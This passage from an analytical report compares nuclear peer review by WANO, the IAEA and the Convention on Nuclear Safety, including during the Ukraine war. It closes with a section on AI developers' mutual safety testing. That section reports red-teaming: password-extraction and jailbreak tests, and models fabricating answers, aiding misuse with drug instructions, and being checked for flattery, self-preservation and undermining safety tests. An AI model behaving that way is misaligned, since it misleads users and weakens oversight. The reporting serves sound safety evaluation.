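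Members would have to vote for a harsh penalty knowing they might later face one themselves. The chief executive of the largest company in each region has an automatic seat on the governing board, according to WANO's *Governance and structure*. Such a board seems unlikely to expel one of the world's biggest operators. In practice WANO has moved towards giving weak plants more help.

The reviews became binding in the sense that members had promised to host them at an agreed frequency. Nobody outside WANO could enforce the promise, and WANO itself could do little more than embarrass a member that broke it.

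### The dispute over publication

Publishing the reviews would have given WANO another way to put pressure on members. WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, called for this at Russia's Atomexpo conference in June 2012. He was a senior executive at the Russian operator Rosenergoatom, had served on the commission and chaired the committee that oversaw the reforms.

Jacques Regaldo, a former EDF executive who became WANO's chairman in March 2013, told Dalrymple that this would not happen any time soon. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he said. He would not even share the results of the reviews WANO had carried out at its own five offices.

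Pressure also came from outside WANO. In May 2013 Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, told WANO's general meeting in Moscow that operators should invite international reviews of their plans for severe accidents and publish the results, according to the IAEA's *World Association of Nuclear Operators Biennial General Meeting*. By then WANO had agreed to exchange more information with the IAEA, but this did not give the public access.

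Prozesky later described a "long debate" among WANO's governors after Fukushima about whether to follow the IAEA's example and publish. He explained in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that they decided WANO could be open about why and how it works, but not about what it finds. Each member signs a confidentiality agreement, and an outsider with a legitimate reason to see the information has to sign one too. The agreement covers good findings as well as bad ones. WANO's "visibility and transparency" project likewise used "transparency" to mean sharing information among members, while the public would get a better website and more publicity about WANO's work.

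TEPCO's experience partly supports both sides. Its staff believed that if they announced a newly discovered risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive precautions and perhaps a long shutdown. People with that fear are more likely to admit a problem to fellow engineers who have promised to keep it quiet, as Regaldo argues. But TEPCO's staff still tried to avoid findings in WANO's reviews, which were confidential, so a promise of secrecy was not enough to make them frank.

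INPO's investigation of the accident is a partial counterexample to Regaldo. TEPCO requested it, and INPO told everyone from the start that it would not be confidential. The investigators interviewed plant and head-office staff and reported bluntly that neither TEPCO nor the wider industry had been ready. But the accident was already public, and TEPCO had good reasons to cooperate. A manager whose plant has had no accident has much more to lose from a critical report.

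WANO could have published less than Asmolov wanted and still put pressure on its members. For instance, a list of stations overdue for review would not have revealed anything a worker had told a reviewer.

### Results by 2013 and 2016

By mid-2013 WANO had carried out 81 reviews since 2011, roughly the pace needed to cover the world's 200 or so stations on the old six-year cycle. A four-year cycle would require about 50 reviews a year, so the Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres first had to hire many more people. WANO had also done 13 reviews of new units before they started up, and had opened an office in Hong Kong to be near the Chinese plants under construction. Regaldo said no silent units were left, although EPRI Journal's 2017 article on WANO reported that Prozesky still came across some.

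In 2016 Prozesky reported that WANO had closed ten of the 12 projects and was putting the last two into effect, and that every station had hosted a review within the required time. Twenty-one stations had been overdue in 2011, some by several years. WANO achieved this improvement without any formal penalty. The extra staff are probably the main reason, since many reviews had been late because regional centres had too few qualified people, and a fine would not have solved that. The involvement of chief executives must have helped too, and so may the rule that let some INPO and Japanese reviews count.

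WANO published no comparable figure for how many weaknesses plants had corrected, which is harder to measure than whether they hosted reviews on time. The SOERs on Fukushima were probably more effective at getting plants to act, because review teams had a list of specific promises to check. National regulators also ordered upgrades in those years, so WANO was not responsible for all the improvements at plants.

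Nuclear Engineering International asked Prozesky whether the reformed WANO would have noticed the problems at Fukushima beforehand. He said only that it would have "a better chance now", which seems fair. A team at Daiichi today would ask how the staff would cope with a long blackout, whether they had practised for one, and whether the emergency equipment would survive a flood. Those questions might well lead the team to the generators. But it would not work out for itself how high a wave could be, or tell TEPCO to build a higher wall. It would depend on the company to show it the 2008 simulations. If TEPCO then decided to do nothing, WANO could take the matter as far as the company's board.

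## War in Ukraine and the growth of China's industry, 2017 to 2026

By 2016 every station had hosted a WANO review within the required time. To keep to that schedule, operators must be able to send engineers into one another's countries. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and seized two nuclear sites whose owners, like Russia's operator, belonged to WANO's Moscow centre. In the same period China was building reactors faster than any other country, and its companies asked for their own WANO centre.

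### A review under sanctions

WANO had already worked in a country that many of its members' governments treated as an adversary. It reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant, which has a Russian-designed reactor, before the plant went into operation. The reactor joined the grid in 2011, while Iran was under United Nations sanctions over its nuclear programme. Ken Ellis, WANO's managing director, told Dalrymple in an interview that the review took place in 2011, but Financial Tribune's *WANO Assessing Bushehr Power Plant* dates the review to 2010 and the end of the follow-up to 2012.

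The sanctions also hindered other safety work. Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, complained that they made it hard for Iranian experts to get visas for IAEA safety meetings, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear safety in Iran, post-Fukushima*. A WANO review largely avoids this problem because the reviewers travel to the plant. Iran had also not taken up an IAEA offer, open since 2002, to review the plant before start-up. One likely reason is that the IAEA also inspects Iran's nuclear programme for signs of weapons work, while WANO has no part in that dispute.

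Public accounts of the first review do not give the team's size or nationalities. For the second, in June 2015, Karimov reported 25 experts working in 12 fields, but not their nationalities. Most may well have come from the Moscow centre's region, where engineers knew the reactor type and had less trouble travelling to Iran. The Bushehr reviews therefore show that WANO could get a team into a sanctioned country, but not that American or West European reviewers took part.

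### Ukraine's plants change centres

Ukraine's working nuclear stations, run by the state company Energoatom, had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. Russian and Ukrainian engineers kept reviewing plants together after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In the summer of 2018, a 12-member team at Tianwan 4 in China included Russians, Ukrainians, Americans, Japanese and South Koreans, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO completes reviews of Leningrad and Tianwan plants*. Neftegaz.RU's *WANO experts score a high level of safety and reliability of Smolensk* describes how five experts from Russia, Ukraine and Armenia followed up on a 2017 review of that Russian plant.

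Meanwhile, Energoatom was moving from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. In February 2017 the two centres jointly reviewed Energoatom's Rivne station, the first time two WANO centres had shared a review. In October 2019, at WANO's general meeting in London, Energoatom signed a memorandum under which the Paris centre would handle all its reviews from 2022. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* gives no reason for the move, though the conflict with Russia is an obvious possible reason. The Moscow centre's chairman also signed the memorandum, so Energoatom did not make the move unilaterally.

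Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Its troops occupied the Chernobyl site and, in early March, the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia station, the largest in Europe. Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism* reported that Petro Kotin, the head of Energoatom, had appealed to the board of the Paris centre for help. He also complained that Russian nuclear engineers, including those at the Moscow centre, were keeping silent about the seizure of a fellow member's plant.

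On 31 March WANO's governing board approved Energoatom's application to transfer to the Paris centre with all 15 of its reactors, including the six under occupation. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) lists the reactors by station. The Chernobyl plant, which no longer generates power but is still a member, followed in July. In Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), its managers explained that they finally decided to move because the Moscow centre had not condemned Russia's actions.

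The governing board acted within five weeks of the invasion, which is fast for an association that took two decades to review every plant. It only had to complete an existing plan, because Energoatom was already due to start having its reviews from Paris that year, with Moscow's written consent. The board had no plan for what to do if one member's government captured another member's plant.

### What WANO could do about Zaporizhzhia

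In September 2022 WANO backed the IAEA's call for a protection zone around Zaporizhzhia and an end to the shelling. It also asked that staff be able to work without interference and that their families be safe.

The next month President Vladimir Putin decreed that the plant was under Russian control. Rosenergoatom, the Russian operator, set up a subsidiary to run it and later appointed a former Energoatom engineer, Yury Chernichuk, as director. A group of European safety regulators replied that Energoatom was the only legitimate holder of the plant's licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*. Rosenergoatom and Energoatom, both members of WANO, now claimed the same plant.

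The governing board responded by drafting a resolution at the general meeting in Prague that October on keeping WANO united in support of Zaporizhzhia and ensuring that no member's station became isolated. The passages quoted in World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* refer to "the plant operator" and "all parties" without saying which company the governors regarded as the operator, and this made the resolution easier for both companies to accept.

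WANO could not use its main tool, peer review, at the plant in most danger. Its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that WANO would normally have scheduled a review at once, but could not send anyone until it was sure its people would be safe. His London office was looking for other kinds of support it could still give.

A peer review would not have removed the danger at Zaporizhzhia, which came from shelling, lost power lines and an occupying army. WANO's members are nuclear operators, not military commanders. The IAEA, whose members are governments, did get its own staff into the plant. The occupation continued, and in January 2026 Ukraine's government was urging other states to discuss suspending Russia from the IAEA's board, as RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine calls for Russia's removal from IAEA* reported.

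WANO's governors returned to the subject at the 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi. This time they promised support to Zaporizhzhia, which was under Russian occupation, and to Kursk, a Russian station near the fighting, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*. They told all members to review WANO's main recommendations on disruptive events, including armed conflict. Naming both plants let the governors address both sides without blaming either.

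They soon used the wording again. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 4 April a reported strike inside the Bushehr site killed a security worker and damaged a support building. WANO (2026) cited the Abu Dhabi resolution and called military activity that affects nuclear plants incompatible with safety, but did not name the attacker. American utilities and the Iranian operator are all members, and this silence probably helps keep them in the association. It also means WANO puts little pressure on any government.

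### The Moscow centre since the invasion

Russia has kept its full place in WANO. In 2026 WANO listed Alexander Shutikov, the head of Rosenergoatom, among its governors, alongside Robert Willard, the head of INPO, and Cedric Lewandowski, who runs EDF's nuclear plants. Vasily Aksenov, who has directed the Moscow centre since 2015, previously worked for Rosenergoatom and another Rosatom company. The centre's members still meet, and the head of the Belarusian plant chaired their general meeting in St Petersburg in October 2025.

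The centre's reviewers appear to come from a different mix of countries than before. BelTA's *International experts to conduct peer review at BelNPP* (2025) announced a team from Russia, China, Iran and Bulgaria for the Belarusian plant in March 2025. Three months later the centre sent a smaller mission to Armenia to advise on keeping stray objects out of equipment. An adviser from the Moscow centre led the mission, joined by two specialists from Russian plants and one from Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant (Armenian NPP, 2025). None of these visitors came from the United States, Japan, South Korea or Ukraine, as some of the Tianwan team had in 2018.

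IAEA teams at Russian plants have changed in a similar way. The IAEA sent experts from Britain, Sweden and the United States, among other countries, to Smolensk in 2011, but its outside experts at Novovoronezh in 2025 came from countries on much better terms with Moscow:

| Plant and year | Organiser | Where the outside experts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Smolensk, Russia, 2011 | IAEA | China, India, Lithuania, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden, UK, US |
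| Tianwan 4, China, 2018 | WANO | Armenia, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine, US |
| Belarusian plant, 2025 | WANO | Bulgaria, China, Iran, Russia |
| Novovoronezh, Russia, 2025 | IAEA | Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran, South Africa |

Four teams are a small sample, and they visited plants in three countries. But the IAEA has no regional centres and recruits its reviewers worldwide, so WANO's structure can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that Western engineers have stopped going to Russia and Belarus, or that their employers no longer send them.

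The Moscow centre still has members outside Russia, including Bulgaria, which belongs to the European Union and NATO. In April 2026, a meeting at Novovoronezh on repair documents brought together staff from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*. Other members may have left, though. The Chernobyl plant's managers listed the Czech Republic in the Moscow centre's area in 2022, but by 2026 Bohdan Zronek, the chief nuclear officer of the Czech utility ČEZ, represented the Paris centre on WANO's governing board.

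### The review of the Akademik Lomonosov

In July 2026 a team from WANO's Moscow centre finished a two-week review of the *Akademik Lomonosov*, the world's only floating nuclear power plant. The plant is moored at Pevek, a Russian Arctic town of about 5,000 people, and supplies it with heat and electricity. Its two reactors are similar to those on an earlier generation of icebreakers. The 13 reviewers covered much the same areas as other WANO teams. The plant's previous review was in 2022, so WANO had kept to its four-year cycle there through more than four years of war.

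All the published results come from the plant's owner, Rosatom. Its press release, Atom Media's *The World’s Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant Completes Scheduled WANO Moscow Center*, said that the reviewers had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director, Viktor Yelagin, said the findings put the plant on a par with Russia's best stations, such as Balakovo and Kalinin. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant 'ranks it on par with Russia's* (2026) repeated these statements and attributed them to Rosatom.

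A lower count could mean that the plant has improved, that the staff had prepared better for the visit, or that the second team was more lenient. The count also doesn't measure severity, and one serious weakness matters more than five minor ones. Rosatom described the reviewers as international but did not give their countries, mentioning only that a Chinese representative took part in a separate review of the plant's branch in St Petersburg.

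Rosatom also has a commercial reason to advertise a good result, since it is building four more floating units and wants to sell such plants abroad. Other operators have publicised good reviews too. In 2020 Bushehr's director announced that the plant had "successfully passed" WANO's assessments, according to IRNA's *Bushehr Nuclear Plant Successfully Passes WANO Assessments* (2020), although a WANO review has no pass mark. Hungary's MVM had also publicised a favourable summary of a confidential report. Readers could not check these claims, but an engineer from a rival company who had been on the review team would know if the host was exaggerating, and could tell colleagues at other WANO members. A team made up mainly of people from Rosatom's plants and its customers has less reason to object.

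### The plan for a Shanghai centre

Four of the world's five largest nuclear stations by operable capacity are now Chinese, according to nuclear-news' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world’s biggest nuclear power plant* (2026). Tianwan, now second to TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will become the largest when its eighth unit starts. That unit is a Russian design and will run on Russian fuel.

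In June 2017 the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), a big state operator, proposed that WANO open a fifth regional centre in Shanghai. China Daily's *CNNC and WANO initiate fifth center in Shanghai* (2017) reported that a council meeting in Paris had backed the idea unanimously and that a members' meeting would confirm it in October. The newspaper presented the centre as part of President Xi Jinping's policy of taking an active role in global governance.

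WANO's members approved nothing until February 2019, when they agreed to a three-stage plan that stopped short of creating a full regional centre. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* describes the stages. WANO would first open a branch office of about 40 people under London's control. The branch would grow into a support centre, still under London, with enough skilled staff to help the other regions. Only after that would the members vote on whether to make it a regional centre like the other four.

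WANO justified the office mainly by its workload. Nuclear Engineering International reported that about two-thirds of the reactors under construction in the world were in China and the rest of Asia, and every new unit needs a review before it starts. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, promised that the office would be international, independent and neutral between reactor technologies. He may have been answering members who feared that it would be an arm of the Chinese industry. WANO's Atlanta office had already been so close to INPO that critics found the whole association too American.

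The trade news agency NucNet reported that the Shanghai office's first director, Joel Bohlmann, would have three deputies, each from a different Chinese company. According to WANO's *Shanghai Office*, the office has 68 staff and is in the second stage of the plan, so it is still a branch of London. Its present director, Chen Hua, sits on WANO's executive team with the directors of the four regional centres, but the office has no regional board of its own and no seats on the governing board. Tom Mitchell, then WANO's chairman, told World Nuclear News in 2025 that work on turning the office into a fifth centre was going ahead.

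TEPCO was among the hosts of WANO's 2026 general meeting, which drew more than 400 people from 38 countries to Tokyo from 28 to 30 September. CNNC will host the next one in Shanghai in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). That meeting would be a natural occasion for the vote on full status. If the members agree, and WANO keeps its rule of three governors per centre, China's operators would probably gain a block of seats. They now have two governors, one representing the Moscow centre and the other the Tokyo centre.

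### Did the regional centres save WANO or divide it?

Energoatom could break with the Moscow centre without leaving WANO, and nobody had to vote on expelling Russia. If a single office had chosen every review team, it would have had to decide before each review of a Ukrainian plant whether Russians could take part. Some other forums lost members. Finland's nuclear regulator withdrew in 2022 from a Multinational Design Evaluation Programme group in which it had worked with Russian and Chinese experts. The programme's *Lessons Learnt from Review of Preliminary Safety Analysis Report* (2025) records the withdrawal but does not give the reason. Mitchell, WANO's chairman, was proud that WANO had "remained united". He had an interest in saying so, but the membership list supports the claim.

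WANO might have survived without its regional centres. Russia and Ukraine both remained in the IAEA, which has no such structure and can choose a different team for each visit. The war had not reduced the operators' need for one another's experience, and WANO's governors had avoided taking sides. The centres did make the separation quick and easy, which is an advantage in an emergency.

On paper, the Moscow centre uses the same standard as the rest of WANO, but it is harder to judge whether it now applies a lower one in practice. A Belarusian instructor who joined a Moscow centre mission to the operator of Russia's nuclear icebreakers in August 2026 called WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria the key document in any peer review, according to Belarusian NPP (2026). The centre has also adopted WANO's newer system of monitoring plants between reviews. Armenian NPP's *Visit of the WANO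 Moscow Centre Experts to the ANPP* (2025) describes an August 2025 visit in which the centre's experts checked the Armenian plant's progress since a 2022 review and forecast the next six months. The Paris centre works under the same programme.

But reviewers still rely on their own judgement, formed largely at their own plants. If Russian-trained engineers mostly review Russian-designed plants, and French and American engineers mostly review others, each group could come to overlook problems the other would notice, even though both use the same documents. No public evidence shows that this has happened anywhere, but WANO's secrecy would keep such evidence from the public.

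WANO could look for it privately. Its London office could compare the four centres' ratings and findings for plants of the same type, or repeat the Rivne experiment by having two centres review one station together. A joint team at a Russian plant may be impossible during the war, but a Chinese, Indian or Turkish plant could host one.

Chinese companies deal with several WANO centres, so their managers are among the few people who can compare how strict the centres are. Tianwan's operator, a CNNC subsidiary, has a governor on the Moscow centre's board, another CNNC company has one on the Tokyo centre's board, and the Atlanta centre also lists members in China. If all the Chinese plants moved to a Shanghai centre, its teams could review them in their own language and with less travel, but WANO would lose much of this ability to compare centres, and the Moscow centre would lose some of its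 remaining outsiders.

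## Reviews run through governments: IAEA missions and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

WANO's members review one another as companies, while their governments run two other review systems through the IAEA in Vienna. A government can invite an international team to inspect one of its plants. Under a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, states also report to one another on how they regulate their own plants. China, Russia and the United States take part in both systems, and both make far more information public than WANO does.

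### Missions by invitation

The IAEA once had stronger powers on paper. Rules from 1960 let it send safety inspectors to certain projects it supported. But it never made an uninvited safety inspection, according to *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, Monica Washington's 1997 note in the New York University Law Review. In 1976 the agency rewrote the rules and replaced "inspections" with "safety missions".

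Under the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme, which began in 1982, the IAEA reviews a plant when the country's government requests a mission. The IAEA names one of its own staff as leader, who visits the plant 12 to 18 months ahead and then assembles a team of up to 16 experts from plants and regulators in other countries. The team cannot include nationals of the host country. The reviewers measure the plant against the IAEA's published safety standards, whereas outsiders cannot read WANO's criteria.

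A recent mission spent 16 days at Unit 2 of South Korea's Shin Kori station between 26 October and 12 November 2026, at the government's request. Its experts came from China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). They praised a virtual system in which field and control-room staff train together, and another that warns the plant of outside hazards in real time. They recommended stronger industrial safety arrangements and better control of radioactive contamination. IANS's *IAEA recommends safety improvements at S. Korean nuclear reactor in Busan* (2026) adds that the team wanted staff to pass on operational information more accurately. A WANO team might well have produced a similar list, since most of these points concern working habits.

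Chinese and American experts could work together at Shin Kori without either country opening a plant to the other. By mid-2013 China had also hosted 19 OSART missions and the United States 12, including follow-up visits.

After a mission, the plant and its regulator comment on the draft report, and the IAEA sends the final version to the government. For 90 days only the agency, the utility and the regulator may see it. The restriction then lapses unless the host country objects, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* Many hosts put the full report online. A smaller team normally returns after about 18 months.

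The programme's weakness is its coverage. A government faces no consequences if it never asks for a mission. In its 2014 audit *Nuclear Safety*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 284 missions and follow-ups in 34 countries over thirty years. France had hosted 44 and India one. Most plants, including Fukushima Daiichi, had never hosted any. Some governments also found the missions burdensome, because the plant had to translate documents into English and industrial countries often paid the full cost.

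### A treaty without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in October 1996. It requires each party to have nuclear safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. A state that cannot make a plant safe enough must shut it down "as soon as practically possible".

No court or agency enforces these duties. Washington describes how countries with few or no reactors wanted compulsory controls run by the IAEA, while those with large nuclear programmes preferred incentives. The negotiators settled on peer pressure. Parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning are supposed to consult one another at a meeting.

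Every three years each party writes a national report, and the others send written questions about it. The NRC prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with INPO, so the industry's own reviewers contributed to the government's account. The parties then meet in Vienna in groups that mix countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each group agrees on a written review of every member that took part, but the process includes no plant visits.

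According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 87 of the 98 parties attended the most recent meeting, in April 2026. They had asked one another 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered. The groups recorded 229 items of praise and 221 challenges or suggestions, but the parties noticed that the groups had not all judged by the same standards.

Thirteen parties filed no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, filed its report late.

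Governments publicise good results much as companies do after a WANO review. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2026), announced four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that everyone at the meeting had agreed that Lithuania was meeting its obligations. Readers can at least compare such statements with the national reports, which are now much easier to get. In 2012, 36 of the 61 parties that wrote a report for a special meeting on Fukushima kept it off the IAEA's public website. The World Nuclear Association dates the first full publication to 2017, and the IAEA now posts every report 90 days after the meeting unless the party that wrote it objects.

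### The three systems compared

| | WANO peer review | OSART mission | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The operator, which has promised to host one every four years | The government, whenever it likes | Nobody; every party must report every three years |
| Who reviews | WANO staff and people from other operators | IAEA staff and experts from foreign plants and regulators | Delegations from other governments |
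| What they review | A station, on site | A plant, on site | A written report |
| Who sees the findings | The host and other WANO members | The public after 90 days, unless the government objects | The public sees the national reports, unless a party objects, and a summary of the meeting |
| Who follows up | A WANO team after two years | An IAEA team after about 18 months, if the host agrees | The other parties, at the next meeting |
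| What happens to a refuser | Other chief executives, and finally WANO, press the company | Nothing | The summary names parties that file no report |

WANO has the best coverage of working plants. Iran, for example, is not a party to the Convention, but its operator belongs to WANO and has hosted reviews at Bushehr. The Convention does better at including people who might suffer from an accident, since only the industry has a voice in WANO. Sixty-one of the Convention's parties have no nuclear power plants. Two of these, Austria and Ireland, can question their neighbours about reactors whose fallout could reach them.

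### Are published reports blander?

Defenders of WANO's secrecy argue that a report meant for the public will be too polite to be useful. Wahlström and colleagues called IAEA reports "quite diplomatic", but they offered no data and had gathered their material from WANO's documents and staff. Outsiders cannot read WANO's reports to check whether they are blunter. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, note that the limited disclosure of review results also makes it hard for researchers to connect WANO's work with what happens at plants.

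The IAEA's public statements do sound alike. *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3* (World Nuclear News, 2026), published the day before the same news service's article on Shin Kori 2, covers a different kind of IAEA review in Japan. In a press release on South Korea's Saeul station, the IAEA (2022) had also praised the operator's commitment to safety and encouraged it to keep improving. These statements don't give enough information to rank the three plants. But they are only announcements, and an OSART report lists every recommendation the team made.

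Two cases give the claim more support. In June 2012, four months after the blackout that managers at Kori 1 had hidden, an IAEA team found no safety problem there, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Finds No Safety Problem At S. Korea's Oldest Nuke Reactors*, though the short news report may have left out criticism. In Japan, a parliamentary inquiry concluded after Fukushima that the nuclear regulator had come under the influence of the companies it oversaw. The IAEA had reviewed the regulator in 2007, and its report did not mention this influence.

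There is also evidence against the claim. OSART teams have sometimes advised against keeping a reactor running without improvements. In the 1990s the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had all its nuclear plants reviewed and put the full text online, and the findings led it to shut several for long periods. INPO's public report on Fukushima was also blunt. In the Ontario Hydro and Fukushima cases, the company itself had asked for the review and wanted an answer.

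So publication may not be the main cause of polite reports. A government requests an OSART mission, comments on the draft and may be embarrassed by the result, and those pressures would remain if the report were secret. The best test would be to compare what WANO and the IAEA found at the same plants at about the same time. Teams from both visited Paks in 1992, and both found that staff did not always follow written procedures. That is a rough comparison and proves little about other plants, but WANO and the IAEA could privately compare their findings for dozens more.

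### The 2014 audit

IAEA officials told the GAO for its 2014 audit that the agency did not systematically track what happened to its recommendations. It learned whether a host had acted on them only if the host agreed to a follow-up mission. The officials explained that member states had never authorised the IAEA to oversee nuclear safety, and that each country was responsible for tracking its own findings.

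Japan's experience showed the danger of this. The 2007 review of its regulator raised problems that an IAEA team found again when it investigated Fukushima in 2011. Nobody had carried out a follow-up mission in between.

The GAO recommended that the State Department and the NRC encourage the IAEA to track its recommendations to regulators and publish their status as far as possible. The State Department agreed only in part. It worried that countries might stop inviting reviews if the IAEA published their progress, and it asked who would pay. The NRC had similar doubts. The GAO pointed out that neither had estimated the cost.

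The IAEA has since published some evidence on plants, which the recommendation did not cover. *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, from World Nuclear News, reports the agency's finding that, by the time of the follow-up, operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on more than 95 per cent of the issues raised by OSART teams. This is encouraging, but the agency was judging its own programme. The figure also excludes plants that never hosted a follow-up, and it includes issues with "satisfactory progress", where the weakness may remain.

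Parties to the Convention now describe in their national reports how they have responded to IAEA missions. That gives the public some of what the GAO wanted, though in each government's own words and spread over dozens of long documents.

### Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA has kept staff at the occupied Zaporizhzhia station since September 2022, while WANO held back its reviewers. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, can also negotiate with the Russian and Ukrainian governments. By early October 2025 the plant had relied on emergency back-up electricity for ten days, and Grossi was discussing with both governments how to restore its outside supply, according to Counter-IED Report's *IAEA* (2025). The agency cannot make either army stop fighting, but its staff can report publicly on conditions at the plant.

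The Convention's parties handled the occupation of Zaporizhzhia less well. Before the 2026 meeting, Russia tried to report on the plant as if it were Russian. Britain argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on it, and that accepting Russia's report could undermine the whole peer review process. The parties adopt their summary by consensus, so they wrote only that one party had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, and noted the disagreement in a footnote. WANO's governors had avoided the question in much the same way in 2022.

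### Can collegial pressure make states comply?

Washington's note makes the fullest legal case for this kind of review. She starts from the fact that states would not accept an international safety inspector, because they distrusted foreign standards, had different reactor designs and disagreed about how much safety they could afford. Peer review avoids this problem by putting pressure on states that stand out. A scientist who presents bad data to colleagues may lose grants and promotions, and Washington expected a state that neglected safety to lose standing in a similar way. She also expected regular reviews to give practical meaning to the treaty's vague duties, and states to accept stricter reviews as they got used to the process.

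The main danger she saw was that reviewers might go easy on a colleague in the hope of similar treatment, or tone down their public comments to protect nuclear power's reputation. She therefore wanted the parties to reach hard conclusions and publicly identify those who fell short, and suggested that small groups visit countries before each meeting. She recognised that publishing bad results could discourage plants from asking for voluntary reviews.

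Her optimism about participation was justified. Thirty-five states had ratified the treaty when she wrote, and membership has nearly tripled since. But Japan is a strong counterexample on compliance. The treaty required an "effective separation" between regulating nuclear power and promoting it, but the regulator in Japan, a party from the start, was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. The parties' four review meetings between 1999 and 2008 did not get Japan to change this, and it restructured its regulation only after Fukushima.

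The parties have only partly followed her advice about naming names. Their 2026 summary lists the countries that filed late or not at all, but reports the safety challenges only as totals and general themes.

Worldwide, the treaty's duties have not become stricter in the way she expected. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amendments that would have required every country to have its regulator reviewed by outsiders and to publish the regulator's safety findings. The United States preferred to change the guidance documents instead of the treaty. In 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration, a set of principles with no legal force, and they were still reaffirming it in 2026. The European Union, which already had the power to pass binding laws, did require its members to have their regulators reviewed by outsiders at least once every ten years.

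## What AI developers have let rivals and outsiders review so far

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have let rivals, a non-profit evaluator and some governments examine parts of their work. However, no international body inspects them the way WANO's teams inspect nuclear plants. Most of the outsiders have tested finished models, and only a few have also studied how a company operates, which is what a WANO team spends its two weeks doing.

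### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Unlike most of WANO's founders, the two companies compete directly for customers, so commercial rivalry does not rule out mutual testing.

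The companies gave each other limited access. Each tested models that the other had already released, and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the connection that outside programmers use. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. The exercise did not cover how either company trained its models or protected them from theft.

In some tests, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score on one set of these tests. In another case, Opus 4 recognised the trick in its written reasoning but still revealed the password. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent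 of the time, while OpenAI's two models refused less often but made up more answers.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine safety tests, among other things, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model from either company appeared seriously misaligned, meaning that none seemed to pursue aims badly at odds with what its makers wanted.

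Anthropic tested OpenAI's models on subjects outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whistleblowing by a model, which gave OpenAI some of the benefit that a nuclear operator hopes to get from visiting reviewers. But neither company could require the other to fix anything, and neither promised to check later whether it had. OpenAI answered Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the reports came out, so the reports covered models that OpenAI was already replacing.

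No second round is publicly known. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. A WANO member is still obliged to review another member after a quarrel, but this exercise depended on the goodwill of two companies.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry has a membership body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not review its members. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to reduce risks from the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and all six companies are American.

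The Frontier Model Forum's main joint programme resembles WANO's exchange of event reports. Its March 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, says that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. For example, a company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness. Members can also report signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could act on its own in dangerous ways.

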